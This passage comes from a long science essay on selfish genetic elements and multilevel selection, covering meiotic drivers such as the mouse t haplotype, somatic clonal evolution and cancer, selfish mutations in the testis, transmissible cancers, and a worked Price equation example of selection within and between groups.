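With these figures, the researchers' model predicts that the *t* haplotype will die out wherever females mate with several males in more than 58% of cases. The Zurich estimate of 61% is too close to this threshold for the model to reliably predict whether the haplotype will die out or survive at a low frequency. The haplotype clearly became rarer, though. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011), an earlier study of the same barn, found that about half of the first 50 adults were carriers. By the summer of 2008, about 9% of the mice were carriers.

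Carroll's group found a different cause in mice descended from wild ones caught in Florida. Over two generations of breeding in cages, the *t* haplotype rose from 9.7% to 15.3% of the relevant chromosomes. The researchers then released 234 of the mice into ten large enclosures, where they had to compete for territory. Among nearly 2,000 offspring, the haplotype's share was 9.4%, although drive was as strong as before. Males without the *t* haplotype were twice as likely to become dominant as subordinate, while the reverse was true of carriers, and dominant males sired 82% of the pups. Carrier females also had fewer pups than other females.

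The results of these two studies differ on some points. Sperm competition had no detectable extra effect in the enclosures, although only 19 litters there had both a carrier and a non-carrier father. In the Zurich barn, carrier females lived longer than other females. The Florida mice also had a version of the *t* haplotype that makes males with two copies sterile and doesn't kill embryos. The *t* haplotype is probably rare for different reasons in different places.

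Both studies also leave it unclear why the *t* haplotype persists, since it was heading for extinction in the barn and in most of the enclosures. Movement between populations may be part of the answer. Carriers are at the greatest disadvantage in crowded populations, and computer simulations in *Selfish migrants* show that selection can then favour *t* haplotypes whose carriers leave home more readily. In small groups of mice, chance also matters more and competition may be milder. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) report in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* that a 2026 model combining many such ecological factors matches the field measurements.

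### Why drivers gather harmful mutations

The mutation that kills *t* embryos plays no part in the *t* haplotype's drive. Drivers tend to accumulate such passenger mutations because several of their genes have to stay together. If crossing-over joined the Distorter's killing gene to a sensitive *Responder*, the new chromosome would destroy the sperm that carried it. *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* calls such combinations "suicide chromosomes". Inversions prevent them, because a flipped segment rarely exchanges DNA with an ordinary one. Selection therefore favours driver chromosomes with inversions, which have appeared independently in drivers of maize, flies, mice and fungi.

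The same inversions stop a chromosome from losing its harmful mutations. Normally, crossing-over can separate a bad mutation from the good genes around it, and selection then removes the mutation but keeps those genes. Inside an inversion, the good and bad genes stay together. Two driver chromosomes with the same inversion could exchange DNA with each other, but they seldom occur in the same animal while the driver is rare. Drive also offsets some of the harm, so a chromosome can keep spreading with mutations that would otherwise have eliminated it.

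DNA comparisons support this explanation. Kelemen and Vicoso (2017) found in *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver* that the *t* haplotype has more protein-changing mutations than the ordinary chromosome. The excess was smaller in stretches that had recently exchanged DNA with an ordinary chromosome, so these rare exchanges apparently repair some of the damage.

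Experiments on a Malaysian stalk-eyed fly show how such damage can affect a living animal. About 20% of the X chromosomes in wild populations carry a driver that disables sperm with a Y chromosome, so a male with it has only daughters. Inversions cover almost all of the driving X. In *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive*, Bradshaw, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compared flies with and without the driving X on three measures of energy use.

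The researchers took muscle from the thorax and measured its oxygen use. The respiratory control ratio, which is higher when mitochondria convert energy more efficiently, averaged 42.5 in ordinary flies and 24.4 in flies with the driver. They then placed 120 live flies in small chambers and recorded the carbon dioxide they gave off at rest. Flies with the driver produced about 28% more. Finally, they fed flies from fine glass tubes for 60 hours. Those with the driver ate about 56% more, whether the food was sugar alone or contained protein. Flies with the driver seem to burn more energy and eat more to make up for poorly working mitochondria.

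The researchers found the differences in females as well as males, and one copy of the driving X raised a female's resting metabolism as much as two did. This driver disables gametes only in males, so sperm killing can't be the main cause. The most likely explanation is the mutations trapped in the inversions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the muscle test used few flies and all the driving X chromosomes came from a single laboratory stock. The researchers had regularly mixed the other chromosomes between the two stocks, so the cause probably lies on the X, but nobody has identified the mutations yet.

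Most of this harm isn't defection as defined here, because the driver gains nothing from it. The driver gains by disabling the sperm that lack it, and in this species even that may do the male little harm. Males with the driver have enlarged testes and deliver about as many working sperm as other males.

### Drivers that leave a population short of males

A driver on the X chromosome can threaten an entire population. Suppose it disables all Y-bearing sperm and does no other harm. A male with the driver then has only daughters and passes it to all of them, whereas an ordinary male passes his X only to his daughters, who make up half of his offspring. While the driver is rare, its copies increase by about 28% per generation. Having more daughters may help the population at first, since females lay the eggs. But as the driver approaches 100% frequency, hardly any males are born and most females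 go unmated.

Laboratory populations of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a North American fly, have died out in this way. *Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010) reports that populations were safer from such a driver when females mated with several males. When each female could mate only once, the driver left the populations without enough males, and they went extinct within nine generations, according to a news report from the University of Exeter.

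In the wild, the same driver has never taken over. Its frequency reaches about 30% near the US-Mexico border and falls to zero in Canada, and this pattern has hardly changed in 80 years. Northern females mate more often than southern ones. Price, Bretman and colleagues (2014) found that part of this difference is inherited, and they argue that sperm competition helps keep the driver rare in the north (*Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?*).

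*Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes how another sex-ratio driver, *Paris* in *D. simulans*, spread from southeast Africa to islands in the Indian Ocean and north as far as Egypt within about two decades. Populations became strongly female-biased soon after it arrived, and recovered when suppressor genes followed a few years later. The extinctions happened in cages where researchers had removed one of the species' defences, but *Paris* shows that a large imbalance between the sexes can also arise in nature without that intervention.

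### How common drive appears to be

Presgraves and colleagues report that meiotic drive, which biologists long treated as a curiosity, has turned up in practically every major group of plants, animals and fungi that geneticists study closely. They expect to find much more, partly because drive is easy to miss. In *Drosophila*, researchers have identified more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes and only one, *Segregation Distorter*, on any other chromosome. Sex chromosomes probably do favour drive, because the X and Y don't exchange DNA and so can't produce a chromosome that carries both a driver and its target and destroys itself. But drivers on sex chromosomes are also easier to detect, because a fly with only daughters attracts attention, while a driver on chromosome 3 might have no noticeable effect.

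A driver also becomes invisible once every individual has two copies, because every gamete then carries it and inheritance looks fair. Suppressed drivers are equally hard to detect. Researchers usually discover both kinds by crossing animals from separate populations, which brings the driver together with chromosomes that have no defence against it. Geneticists had long regarded *Stellate*, a well-known gene family in *D. melanogaster*, as the remains of an extinct driver, but Larracuente and her co-authors summarise a 2026 study which concludes that it is probably still active in wild flies.

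Drivers can last a long time even though they tend to become hard to detect. The *wtf* genes have persisted in fission yeasts for more than 100 million years, partly by moving to new sites in the genome where they can drive again. In another fungus, *Podospora*, two spore-killing genes sit inside a giant transposon, so the same piece of DNA both moves around the genome and biases its own inheritance.

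The evidence from humans is less clear. Zanders (2022), in *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel's law?*, includes humans among the species with drivers, and Presgraves and colleagues cite evidence that certain fused human chromosomes reach the egg more than half the time. A systematic review published in 2026 found that most claims of biased inheritance in humans were preliminary or contradictory, often because researchers used small samples or selected families in ways that distort the ratios. Weak drive is especially hard to establish. If a variant reached 52% of children instead of 50%, detecting the difference reliably would take several thousand births to parents with one copy.

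## How does selection among a body's cells lead to cancer?

The mutations behind most cancers spread within one body because the cells that carry them leave more descendants than neighbouring cells. Unlike transposons and meiotic drivers, which spread by reaching more offspring than other genes do, these mutations are not passed to offspring and disappear when the body dies.

### How a clone grows

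The cells of a body all descend from one fertilised egg, but copying errors and damage gradually make their DNA differ. Each cell passes its mutations to its daughters. Most mutations don't affect the cell, but a few, called driver mutations, raise its fitness, so that it leaves more descendants in the tissue than its neighbours do. These descendants form a clone. As the clone grows, some of its cells acquire further driver mutations and start larger clones of their own. Biologists call this process clonal evolution.

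In tissues that constantly renew themselves, the competition takes place among the stem cells and other dividing cells that produce the rest. In the lining of the oesophagus, for example, only the cells in the bottom layer divide. The others mature, move up through the layers and fall off the surface. When a cell in the bottom layer divides, both daughters may keep dividing, both may mature, or one may keep dividing while the other matures. In healthy tissue the first two outcomes are equally common, so each division leaves one dividing cell on average and the tissue stays the same size.

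If a fraction $p$ of divisions produce two dividing cells and a fraction $q$ produce none, a single cell has on average

$$(1 + p - q)^n$$

dividing descendants after $n$ rounds of division. Suppose that both fractions are 10% in healthy cells, and that a mutation changes them to 11% and 9%. Each division then leaves 1.02 dividing cells, and after 100 rounds the average clone has about seven. Four in five of these mutants would still die out by chance, because a lone cell whose daughters both mature leaves no clone. But the survivors can grow large, even though the mutation doesn't make any cell divide faster.

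A large clone is also more likely to acquire the next mutation, so anything that keeps clones small protects against cancer. Suppose a second driver mutation arises once in ten million cell divisions, and cells divide once a week. A single line of cells would take almost 200,000 years on average to acquire it. A clone of 10,000 dividing cells would have about a 5% chance of acquiring it each year. Martincorena (2019) points out in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* that the probability of collecting several driver mutations in one clone therefore rises geometrically with clone size.

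Later steps often involve damage to whole chromosomes. In cancers of the flat cells that line the oesophagus, mouth and skin, mutant clones usually spread first through tissue that looks normal, according to Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. Some clones then gain or lose large pieces of chromosome, which changes many genes at once. A mutation's fitness also depends on the state of the tissue, according to the same review, because chronic injury or inflammation can favour a clone that would otherwise have gained nothing. Surrounding cells can even put a mutant cell at a disadvantage. In the mouse pancreas and intestine, healthy cells push out neighbours with a mutation in *Ras*, a well-known cancer gene, according to *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis* (2024).

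### Mutant clones in a healthy oesophagus

Driver mutations are common in people without cancer. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, examined the oesophagus of nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75 with no known oesophageal disease. They cut the lining into 844 pieces of two square millimetres and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each piece, deeply enough to detect many mutations present in less than 1% of the DNA. The tissue looked normal under the microscope, but cells each carried at least several hundred mutations in donors in their twenties and more than 2,000 late in life.

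To find out whether selection had enlarged the clones, the researchers compared two kinds of mutation. Some mutations change the protein that a gene encodes. Others are silent, because several DNA spellings can stand for the same building block of a protein. Silent mutations show how often a mutation would reach a detectable number of cells by chance. If protein-changing mutations are $\omega$ times as common as that baseline predicts, then a fraction

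$$1 - \frac{1}{\omega}$$

of them owe their presence to selection. For mutations that cut a protein short, $\omega$ was about 8.6 across the 74 genes, so selection had expanded roughly 88% of those clones. Fourteen genes showed clear selection individually.

The most common target was *NOTCH1*, the gene for a surface receptor that helps to control when cells mature. In the three donors under 40, 1–6% of the lining had a *NOTCH1* mutation, compared with about 30–80% in five of the six older donors. The second most common was *TP53*, a gene that normally helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying. Across all donors, 5–10% of the lining had a *TP53* mutation, and in the oldest donor the figure was 20–37%. That donor also had a clone of more than four square millimetres in which every cell had one damaged copy of *TP53*. Three groups of cells within it had separately acquired damage to the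 second copy. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer* (2026) reports that a later study found such clones from early childhood onwards, and that alcohol sped up their growth.

Tumours show almost the reverse pattern. Only about 10% of the corresponding oesophageal cancers have a *NOTCH1* mutation, while more than 90% have one in *TP53*. If half of an older person's cells have mutant *NOTCH1* and produce a tenth of the tumours, each mutant cell is about one ninth as likely to start a tumour as a cell without the mutation. By the same arithmetic, a cell with mutant *TP53* is around a hundred times more likely to start one. These figures are rough, and some tumours may have acquired the mutations after they started. If so, cells with either mutation are less likely to start a tumour than these figures suggest.

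The result is milder in the lining of the mouth. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, sequenced cheek swabs from 1,042 people. In those aged 65 to 85, about 10% of cells had a driver mutation in *NOTCH1*, compared with 16% of head and neck tumours. For *TP53* the figures were 3% and 69%. So *NOTCH1* clones in the mouth seem to carry about the same cancer risk as ordinary cells. They also detected selection against some mutations. Those that cut short the proteins of essential genes were 31% rarer than expected, presumably because many of the cells that had them died out.

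### How losing Notch1 helps a clone and slows a tumour

The comparison between tissue and tumours shows only a correlation. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, tested the effect of losing the gene in mice. They bred mice in which they could delete one or both copies of *Notch1* (the mouse version of the gene) in scattered cells, and marked those cells with a fluorescent protein. Clones that had lost one copy outgrew normal clones, and those that had lost both grew larger still.

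The mutant cells divided no faster than normal cells. The researchers labelled cells that were copying their DNA and followed the daughters for 48 hours. Fewer of the mutant daughters than of the normal ones had matured and left the bottom layer, which is the small shift between $p$ and $q$ described above. Normal cells at the edge of a clone that lacked *Notch1* entirely also matured and left more often than normal cells further away, which made room for the mutants. Part of the mutants' gain therefore came from their effect on competitors, as with *Segregation Distorter* and its rival sperm.

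A cell that loses one copy of Notch1 already has an advantage, so it multiplies into many cells that can then lose the second. In ordinary mice, patches without the Notch1 protein covered 12% of the oesophagus at 65 weeks, compared with 78% in mice whose cells started with only one working copy. Human tissue shows the same two steps. Among 70 samples with *NOTCH1* mutations from middle-aged and elderly donors, 73% had probably lost or altered both copies.

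The lining of the oesophagus did not grow out of control when the researchers deleted both copies of the gene throughout it. A year later, its thickness, cell density and rate of division were normal. The mutants have an advantage only next to cells that still have the gene. Once the mutants have replaced those cells, $w_i$ equals $\bar w$ in the earlier formula for a variant's share, and the balance between dividing and maturing returns to normal.

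The researchers gave mice a cancer-causing chemical and a drug that promotes tumours in this experiment. Mice without *Notch1* in the oesophagus developed about as many tumours as the other mice, but the tumours were smaller and their cells divided less. An antibody that blocks the Notch1 receptor also slowed the growth of existing tumours in ordinary mice. Abby and her colleagues conclude that the mutations are beneficial in normal tissue, because tumours grow better with a working *Notch1*. The human data fit this conclusion, but the experiments used chemically induced tumours in mice, so they can't show whether *NOTCH1* clones do some other harm over a human lifetime.

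Selection among cells favours whatever leaves more descendant cells, so its effect on the body can be good, bad or negligible. *NOTCH1* clones displace their neighbours until they fill much of an organ, but as far as anyone can tell the person is no worse off, and may be slightly better protected against cancer. Clones with *TP53* mutations also outcompete their neighbours, though rival clones hold them back, and they are much more dangerous.

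### What cells must do for a body to work

To tell which local gains are harmful, we need an account of what a body requires of its cells. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) proposed five foundations of multicellular cooperation and described cancer as cheating on them. By cheating they mean breaking a shared rule in a way that raises the cell's own fitness, which need not be an evolved strategy. In *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025), three of the same researchers and a new co-author added a sixth foundation, proximity maintenance.

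| Foundation | Cells in a healthy body | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation inhibition | divide only when the body's signals allow it | keep dividing |
| Controlled cell death | die when damaged or no longer needed | survive |
| Division of labour | mature into specialised types | stay immature or lose their specialisation |
| Resource allocation | share a common supply of oxygen and nutrients | attract new blood vessels and take more than their share |
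| Maintenance of the extracellular environment | build and repair the material between cells | break it down or make it acidic |
| Proximity maintenance (added in 2025) | stay with their own tissue | invade other tissues and spread |

In 2015, before this addition, the researchers had classed the spread of tumours to other organs as damage to the extracellular environment, since invading cells often break through the sheet of protein beneath their tissue. But a cell that leaves its tissue also stops cooperating with the cells around it, whether or not it damages anything on the way. Staying together also means that cooperating cells can't move away from a cheater, so bodies need ways to detect and remove cheaters where they are, such as the immune system.

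Complex multicellular life has evolved independently at least ten times, in animals, plants, fungi and several groups of algae. Aktipis and her colleagues surveyed reports of abnormal growths across these groups and found cancer or something like it in all of them. The most widespread feature was that cells failed to specialise properly.

The survey is better evidence that such disorder is common than that cheating causes it. The researchers often inferred cheating from how a growth looked. For example, 7 of 95 brittle stars (relatives of starfish) collected near Plymouth had dark lesions full of immature, rapidly dividing pigment cells, and the researchers counted this as cheating on both cell division and the division of labour. Nobody had measured whether those cells left more descendants than their neighbours. The sequencing studies of the oesophagus and mouth test for such an advantage,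 but they cover only a few human tissues.

A *NOTCH1* clone fits the 2015 definition of a cheater because its cells mature less often than they should and benefit from it. But it doesn't defect in the sense used here, which also requires harm to the whole. The foundations are the rules that usually matter to a body, and showing that breaking one did any damage requires a separate measurement.

### Why each cancer evolves from scratch

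By the time a tumour threatens a person's life, its cells may have acquired several ways of surviving and spreading. With rare exceptions, tumours in other people don't inherit these adaptations, because tumour cells die with their host, as Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023) note in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*. Children can inherit some gene variants that raise the risk of cancer, but they don't inherit a tumour's own mutations.

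A cancer therefore has at most one lifetime in which to evolve, whereas *wtf* genes have had more than 100 million years. Yet cancers in different people closely resemble each other. Maley and colleagues attribute this to selection, because breaking the same rules gives a cell an advantage in every body. The body's defences against cancer do accumulate over generations, because people who survive long enough to have children pass on genes that suppress tumours.

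### Selfish selection in the testis

Mutations in sperm-producing stem cells are an exception, because they can reach the next generation. These stem cells line the tubules of the testis and divide throughout a man's adult life. If a mutation makes one of them more likely to produce two stem cells when it divides, its descendants spread along the tubule and produce a growing share of the sperm.

Maher, Ralph and colleagues (2018) looked for such clones in 276 small pieces of testis from five men, most of them elderly (*Selfish mutations dysregulating RAS-MAPK signaling are pervasive in aged human testes*). They confirmed 61 different mutations, many of which doctors already knew from tumours or from children with developmental disorders. One mutation appeared in seven adjoining pieces, as expected of a clone growing along a single tubule.

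Most of the mutations increase the activity of a signalling pathway that controls cell growth. In a child, who inherits the mutation in every cell, the same overactivity can cause serious disorders such as Apert syndrome, in which the bones of the skull fuse too early. Some of these mutations occur in children up to 1,000 times more often than the normal mutation rate would predict. This is because the stem cells that carry them multiply in the testis, not because the mutations arise unusually often there. The risk to a child therefore increases with the father's age.

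In *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* (2025), Neville, Lawson and colleagues set out to measure the whole effect by sequencing 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75. Almost every mutation in semen is present in only a tiny fraction of the sperm, and ordinary sequencing makes too many errors to detect mutations that rare. They therefore used a method that reads both strands of each DNA molecule, which lets it detect a mutation in a single sperm. They sequenced the protein-coding parts of nearly all genes in 38 samples, and a panel of 263 cancer genes in all 81.

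They found 40 genes in which mutations gave stem cells an advantage, 31 of them newly identified. Across all genes, $\omega$ was only 1.07, which means that selection had favoured about 6.5% of the protein-changing mutations. Even so, selection greatly raised the share of sperm with a probable disease-causing mutation. The researchers estimated this share at 2% in men aged 30 and 4.5% in men aged 70, compared with the 0.7% and 1.6% they would have expected without selection.

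These percentages don't measure the risk to a child, because some of the mutations may prevent fertilisation or end the pregnancy early, and most men have children at a younger age than the average man in the study. The estimate is also incomplete, because known driver mutations account for only about a third of the disease-causing mutations and the normal mutation rate accounts for another third. The researchers suspect that the rest comes largely from driver genes not yet identified.

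Selection in the testis and selection among people often work in opposite directions. In 27 of 31 genes where disabling mutations were unusually common in sperm, such mutations were rarer than expected in the general population, presumably because people who inherit them have fewer children. The four exceptions included *MIB1*, in which disabling mutations are more common in the population than expected, apparently because the testis produces them faster than selection among people removes them.

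These mutations gain their advantage differently from meiotic drivers. A stem cell with the mutation on one chromosome still passes it to half of its sperm, but the total share of sperm with the mutation rises as these stem cells become more numerous. This happens only once, because a son who inherits the mutation has it in all of his stem cells, where it no longer helps any of them against the others. He then passes it to the usual half of his children. A meiotic driver gains again in every carrier that has one copy.

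For this reason, selfish selection in the testis mostly acts like a higher mutation rate. If new copies of a harmful variant appear in a fraction $\mu$ of eggs and sperm, and carriers have a fraction $s$ fewer children, the variant's frequency settles near

$$\hat q \approx \frac{\mu}{s}.$$

Expansion in the testis can raise $\mu$ a thousandfold, which makes the variant a thousand times more common. But the variant doesn't spread through the population as a driver can. If the disorder prevents carriers from having children, every case is a new mutation.

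### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers have outlived the animal in which they arose, because their cells can pass directly to another animal and grow there. Biologists have found these transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several bivalves (clams, mussels and cockles). The dog tumour spreads mainly through mating, and the devil tumours through bites. Bivalves take in cancer cells from the seawater they filter for food, according to *Open questions* (2018).

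Genetic evidence shows that the cancer cells themselves spread a leukaemia-like disease among soft-shell clams. Biologists had long suspected a virus or pollution. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* (2016) reports that the cancer cells of different clams have copies of a retrotransposon at exactly the same places in their DNA. A retrotransposon is unlikely to insert itself at the same places independently in each clam, so the cells must descend from a single clone.

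The dog tumour probably began more than 4,000 years ago and has since spread across continents. *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits* (2023) reports eight known lineages in bivalves and two in devils. Both devil lineages are less than fifty years old, and they have killed up to 80% of the devils in some places. Bivalve cancers can also cross between species. *A single clonal lineage of transmissible cancer* (2019) traced the cancers of two mussel species, one in South America and one in Europe, to the same clone.

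These lineages can keep adaptations that an ordinary tumour would lose, including ways of surviving an unrelated animal's immune system. They are also no longer parts of a whole in the usual sense. The dog tumour began as a part of one dog that multiplied at the expense of that dog's body, but in every dog since it has been a parasite with its own means of reaching the next host.

### Cheaters, throwbacks or victims of disordered tissue?

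Not everyone accepts that tumour cells are cheaters. On one rival view, they have reverted to the behaviour of their single-celled ancestors. On another, cells become abnormal because the tissue has lost its organisation. The disagreement matters for comparisons with selfish genes because, if a tumour results only from disordered tissue, the whole has malfunctioned and no part need have gained anything.

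The best evidence for the cheater account is the excess of protein-changing mutations in growing clones, which is hard to explain unless those mutations helped the cells to multiply. Its main difficulty is that tumour cells also cooperate. Capp and his colleagues describe a breast cancer in which one group of cells depended on a growth signal that only another group made, and a mouse lung cancer in which two cell types spread to other organs together but neither could do so alone. But a cell can be selfish towards the body and still benefit its neighbours in the tumour, especially if they are close relatives. Tumour cells also inherit the genes that healthy cells use to cooperate, and may simply switch them on. Some tumour cells cheat in turn by using the growth signals without making any, and they can sometimes drive the cooperating cells to extinction.

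The throwback view starts from the fact that single-celled organisms already had many of the abilities a body depends on. Maley and colleagues explain that microbes can regulate their division, undergo programmed death, stick together and even specialise. Multicellular organisms brought these abilities under the control of the group. If that control fails, single-celled behaviour could reappear, which would also explain why cancers resemble each other so closely.

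But free-living microbes stop dividing when food runs out, and cancer cells often don't, so in this respect they have lost an ability that their single-celled ancestors had. Some researchers hope to exploit this failure by having patients fast before chemotherapy, so that healthy cells stop dividing and are harmed less by drugs that attack dividing cells. The reuse of old genes probably explains which behaviours are available to a tumour, and selection among cells explains why some of those behaviours spread.

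Bukkuri and Adler (2024), in *Of criminals and cancer*, collect the evidence for disordered tissue as a cause of cancer. In experiments from the 1970s, researchers injected cells from a mouse tumour into early embryos, and the cells helped to form normal tissues and organs. Some cancers have no known cancer-causing mutation. In animals with implants made of inert material, pores smaller than 0.22 micrometres greatly increased the number of tumours, while pores larger than 0.45 micrometres produced none. Since the material is inert, Bukkuri and Adler suggest that the implants cause cancer by disrupting communication between cells.

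They argue that genes and tissue matter equally. In their computer model of 1,000 connected cells, cancer spread more easily when mutations were frequent and when each cell had few neighbours. The second result is weak evidence, because the model's rules allow normal neighbours to kill cancer cells or make them less abnormal.

The embryo experiments show that surroundings can override a cell's tendency to form a tumour, although the cells came from an unusual kind of tumour that closely resembles early embryonic tissue. The implants are harder to interpret because they may cause chronic inflammation, which can damage DNA and change which mutant clones have an advantage. Cancers without known mutations may be the most serious problem for the cheater account, but sequencing can miss changes outside the genes or rearrangements of chromosomes. Cells can also pass on chemical marks that switch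 genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence, and some childhood brain tumours with few mutations have abnormal marks of this kind. Selection can act on any difference that daughter cells inherit, so these tumours could still have evolved by competition between cells.

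## What conditions do the three cases share?

Transposons, meiotic drivers and mutant cells multiply in different ways, but all spread because they leave more copies than rival parts of the same organism. They therefore spread by natural selection, which requires the same few conditions in any population, whether of molecules, cells or animals. Selection among parts can occur without harming the organism, so a part must meet further conditions to spread at the organism's expense.

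### Variation, heredity and differences in fitness

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and these differences in fitness are heritable. Heritability means that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also do. A population evolves as long as all three principles hold.

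Lewontin argued that these principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences, not just to organisms. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues evolved RNA molecules in a test tube that contained little more than an enzyme to copy them and the building blocks for new copies. When the researchers added a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary molecules doubled in number every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary type by more than 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other.

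Lewontin counted both tumours and ordinary wound healing as selection among cells. Cells near a wound divide faster than other cells, but they return to their normal rate once the tissue has healed. Tumour cells pass their faster growth on to their daughters, and this heredity lets the change last and further changes add to it.

His three principles are a good guide but not an exact definition. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every A cell divides once a day and every B cell once every two days. Each cell leaves two daughters, so the two types have equal fitness if we only count offspring. Yet after ten days one A cell has 1,024 descendants and one B cell has 32. When generations differ in length, we have to measure fitness per unit of time. This matters when we compare parts with wholes, because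 parts usually reproduce much faster.

A type can also become more common by chance, or because it occurs together with another trait that aids reproduction. Godfrey-Smith excludes such cases by requiring that the variation itself cause the difference in reproduction. The definition of defection excludes passenger genes in the same way.

This requirement can be hard to check. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, discuss a study of pancreatic cancer that found more new copies of the retrotransposon LINE-1 in secondary tumours than in the original ones. Some LINE-1 elements might have been better at copying themselves, or the cells in the secondary tumours might have silenced them less. In the second case, any difference in the elements' fitness would come from the cells rather than from the elements themselves.

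### What turns competition into conflict

Selection among cells is often useful to the body. When an infection begins, immune cells whose antibodies fit the invader multiply faster than other immune cells. They meet all of Lewontin's conditions, and the body is better off. For a part to spread while harming the whole, four more conditions seem to matter:

- **Independent replication.** The number of copies of the part can change without a matching change in the number of wholes.
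- **A local advantage at the whole's cost.** The effect that helps the part against its rivals also harms the organism.
- **Enough generations.** The part has time to become common.
- **Weak or slow selection on wholes.** Selection among organisms doesn't remove the part before it spreads.

Independent replication doesn't produce conflict by itself. Many tumour cells contain small circles of DNA outside their chromosomes, sometimes hundreds. When the cell divides, each circle goes to one daughter cell or the other at random, and Laplane and colleagues report recent evidence that the circles often don't follow the normal schedule for copying DNA. But they frequently contain genes that help the tumour cell grow, so the circle and the cell both benefit, and only the patient is harmed.

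The table tests all seven conditions against the three cases.

| Condition | Transposons | Meiotic drive | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Some copies can move and others can't | A carrier has a driver and an ordinary variant | Some cells have driver mutations |
| Heredity | New copies usually have the same sequence | Offspring receive the driver, often within an inversion | Daughter cells inherit the mutations, but only within one body |
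| Differences in fitness | Active elements add copies | The driver reaches more than half of the offspring | Mutant cells leave more dividing descendants |
| Independent replication | Yes, elements add copies within a genome | In part: cells copy the driver normally, but its transmission is biased | Yes, cells divide many times in one lifetime |
| Local advantage at the whole's cost | Often, though the harm per copy is usually small | Often, but drive into the egg can be nearly harmless | In dangerous clones, but apparently not in most *NOTCH1* clones |
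| Enough generations | Tens of host generations can suffice | Tens of host generations can suffice | Decades of cell division |
| Weak or slow selection on wholes | Usually weak | Sometimes strong, but drive can outweigh it | Too slow to stop a tumour within one body |

Drive meets the condition of independent replication only loosely, because a driver changes which copies reach the next generation without making extra ones. So a part doesn't need to replicate independently if it can change its share in some other way.

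Cancer differs from the other two cases because an ordinary tumour's mutations never reach the next generation of hosts. Laplane and colleagues point out that two levels of selection can interact only if the results of both reach that generation. Selection among hosts can balance transposition by removing the transposon copies it adds, but it cannot balance selection within an ordinary tumour in this way.

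Similar conflicts occur outside the cell nucleus. Mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, have their own small genomes and multiply inside the cell. Some genomes that have lost a stretch of DNA replicate faster than complete ones and can take over a cell. Lewontin describes a comparable variant in the mould *Aspergillus* that suppresses the normal particles around it. Its share rises within mixed colonies, but a colony that contains only the variant dies. Together, these two effects keep the variant at an intermediate level.

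### Selection within groups and between them

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price found a way to add up selection at two levels. His equation can treat an organism as a group of parts, some of them selfish. For groups of equal size, the change in the overall selfish share is

$$\Delta \bar x = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W_g, x_g)}{\bar W} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(W_g\,\Delta x_g)}{\bar W}.$$

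Here $x_g$ is the selfish share in group $g$, and $W_g$ is the average number of copies its members leave. $\bar W$ is the average of $W_g$ over all groups, and $\Delta x_g$ is the change in the selfish share within a group. $\operatorname{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is negative if groups with a larger selfish share tend to grow less, and $\operatorname{E}$ is the average over groups. The first term is the effect of selection between groups, and the second is the effect of selection within them.

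In a hypothetical example, two groups have ten units each, of which two are selfish in the first group and eight in the second. A cooperator leaves $2 - x$ copies, where $x$ is the share of selfish units in its group, and a selfish unit in the same group leaves 0.5 more.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish share at the start | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Copies per cooperator | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Copies per selfish unit | 2.3 | 1.7 |
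| Average copies per unit | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Size after one generation | 19 | 16 |
| Selfish share after one generation | 0.242 | 0.85 |

The more cooperative group grows more. It averages 1.9 copies, 0.15 above the overall mean of 1.75, and its selfish share is 0.3 below the mean of 0.5. The other group deviates by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so the covariance is $-0.15 \times 0.3 = -0.045$. Dividing by 1.75 shows that selection between groups changes the mean selfish share by −0.026.

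The selfish share rises within both groups. Multiplying each group's rise by its average number of copies gives $1.9 \times 0.0421 = 0.08$ for the first group and $1.6 \times 0.05 = 0.08$ for the second. Dividing 0.08 by the overall average of 1.75 copies gives a change of +0.046. The within-group and between-group effects add up to 0.02, so the overall selfish share rises from 0.50 to 0.52. A direct count gives the same share, with 18.2 of the 35 units now selfish. If the selfish type took over completely, each unit would leave 1.5 copies, compared with 2 in a population of cooperators.

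Whether the selfish share rises depends on the size of the local advantage and on how the units are distributed. In these two groups, it rises only if selfish units leave at least 0.36 more copies than their neighbours. If one group were entirely selfish and the other entirely cooperative, the two types would not compete within either group, and the cooperators would gain overall. If both groups were half selfish, they would grow equally fast, so only selection within groups would change the selfish share. Drive also depends on distribution, since a driver gains only in carriers with one copy.

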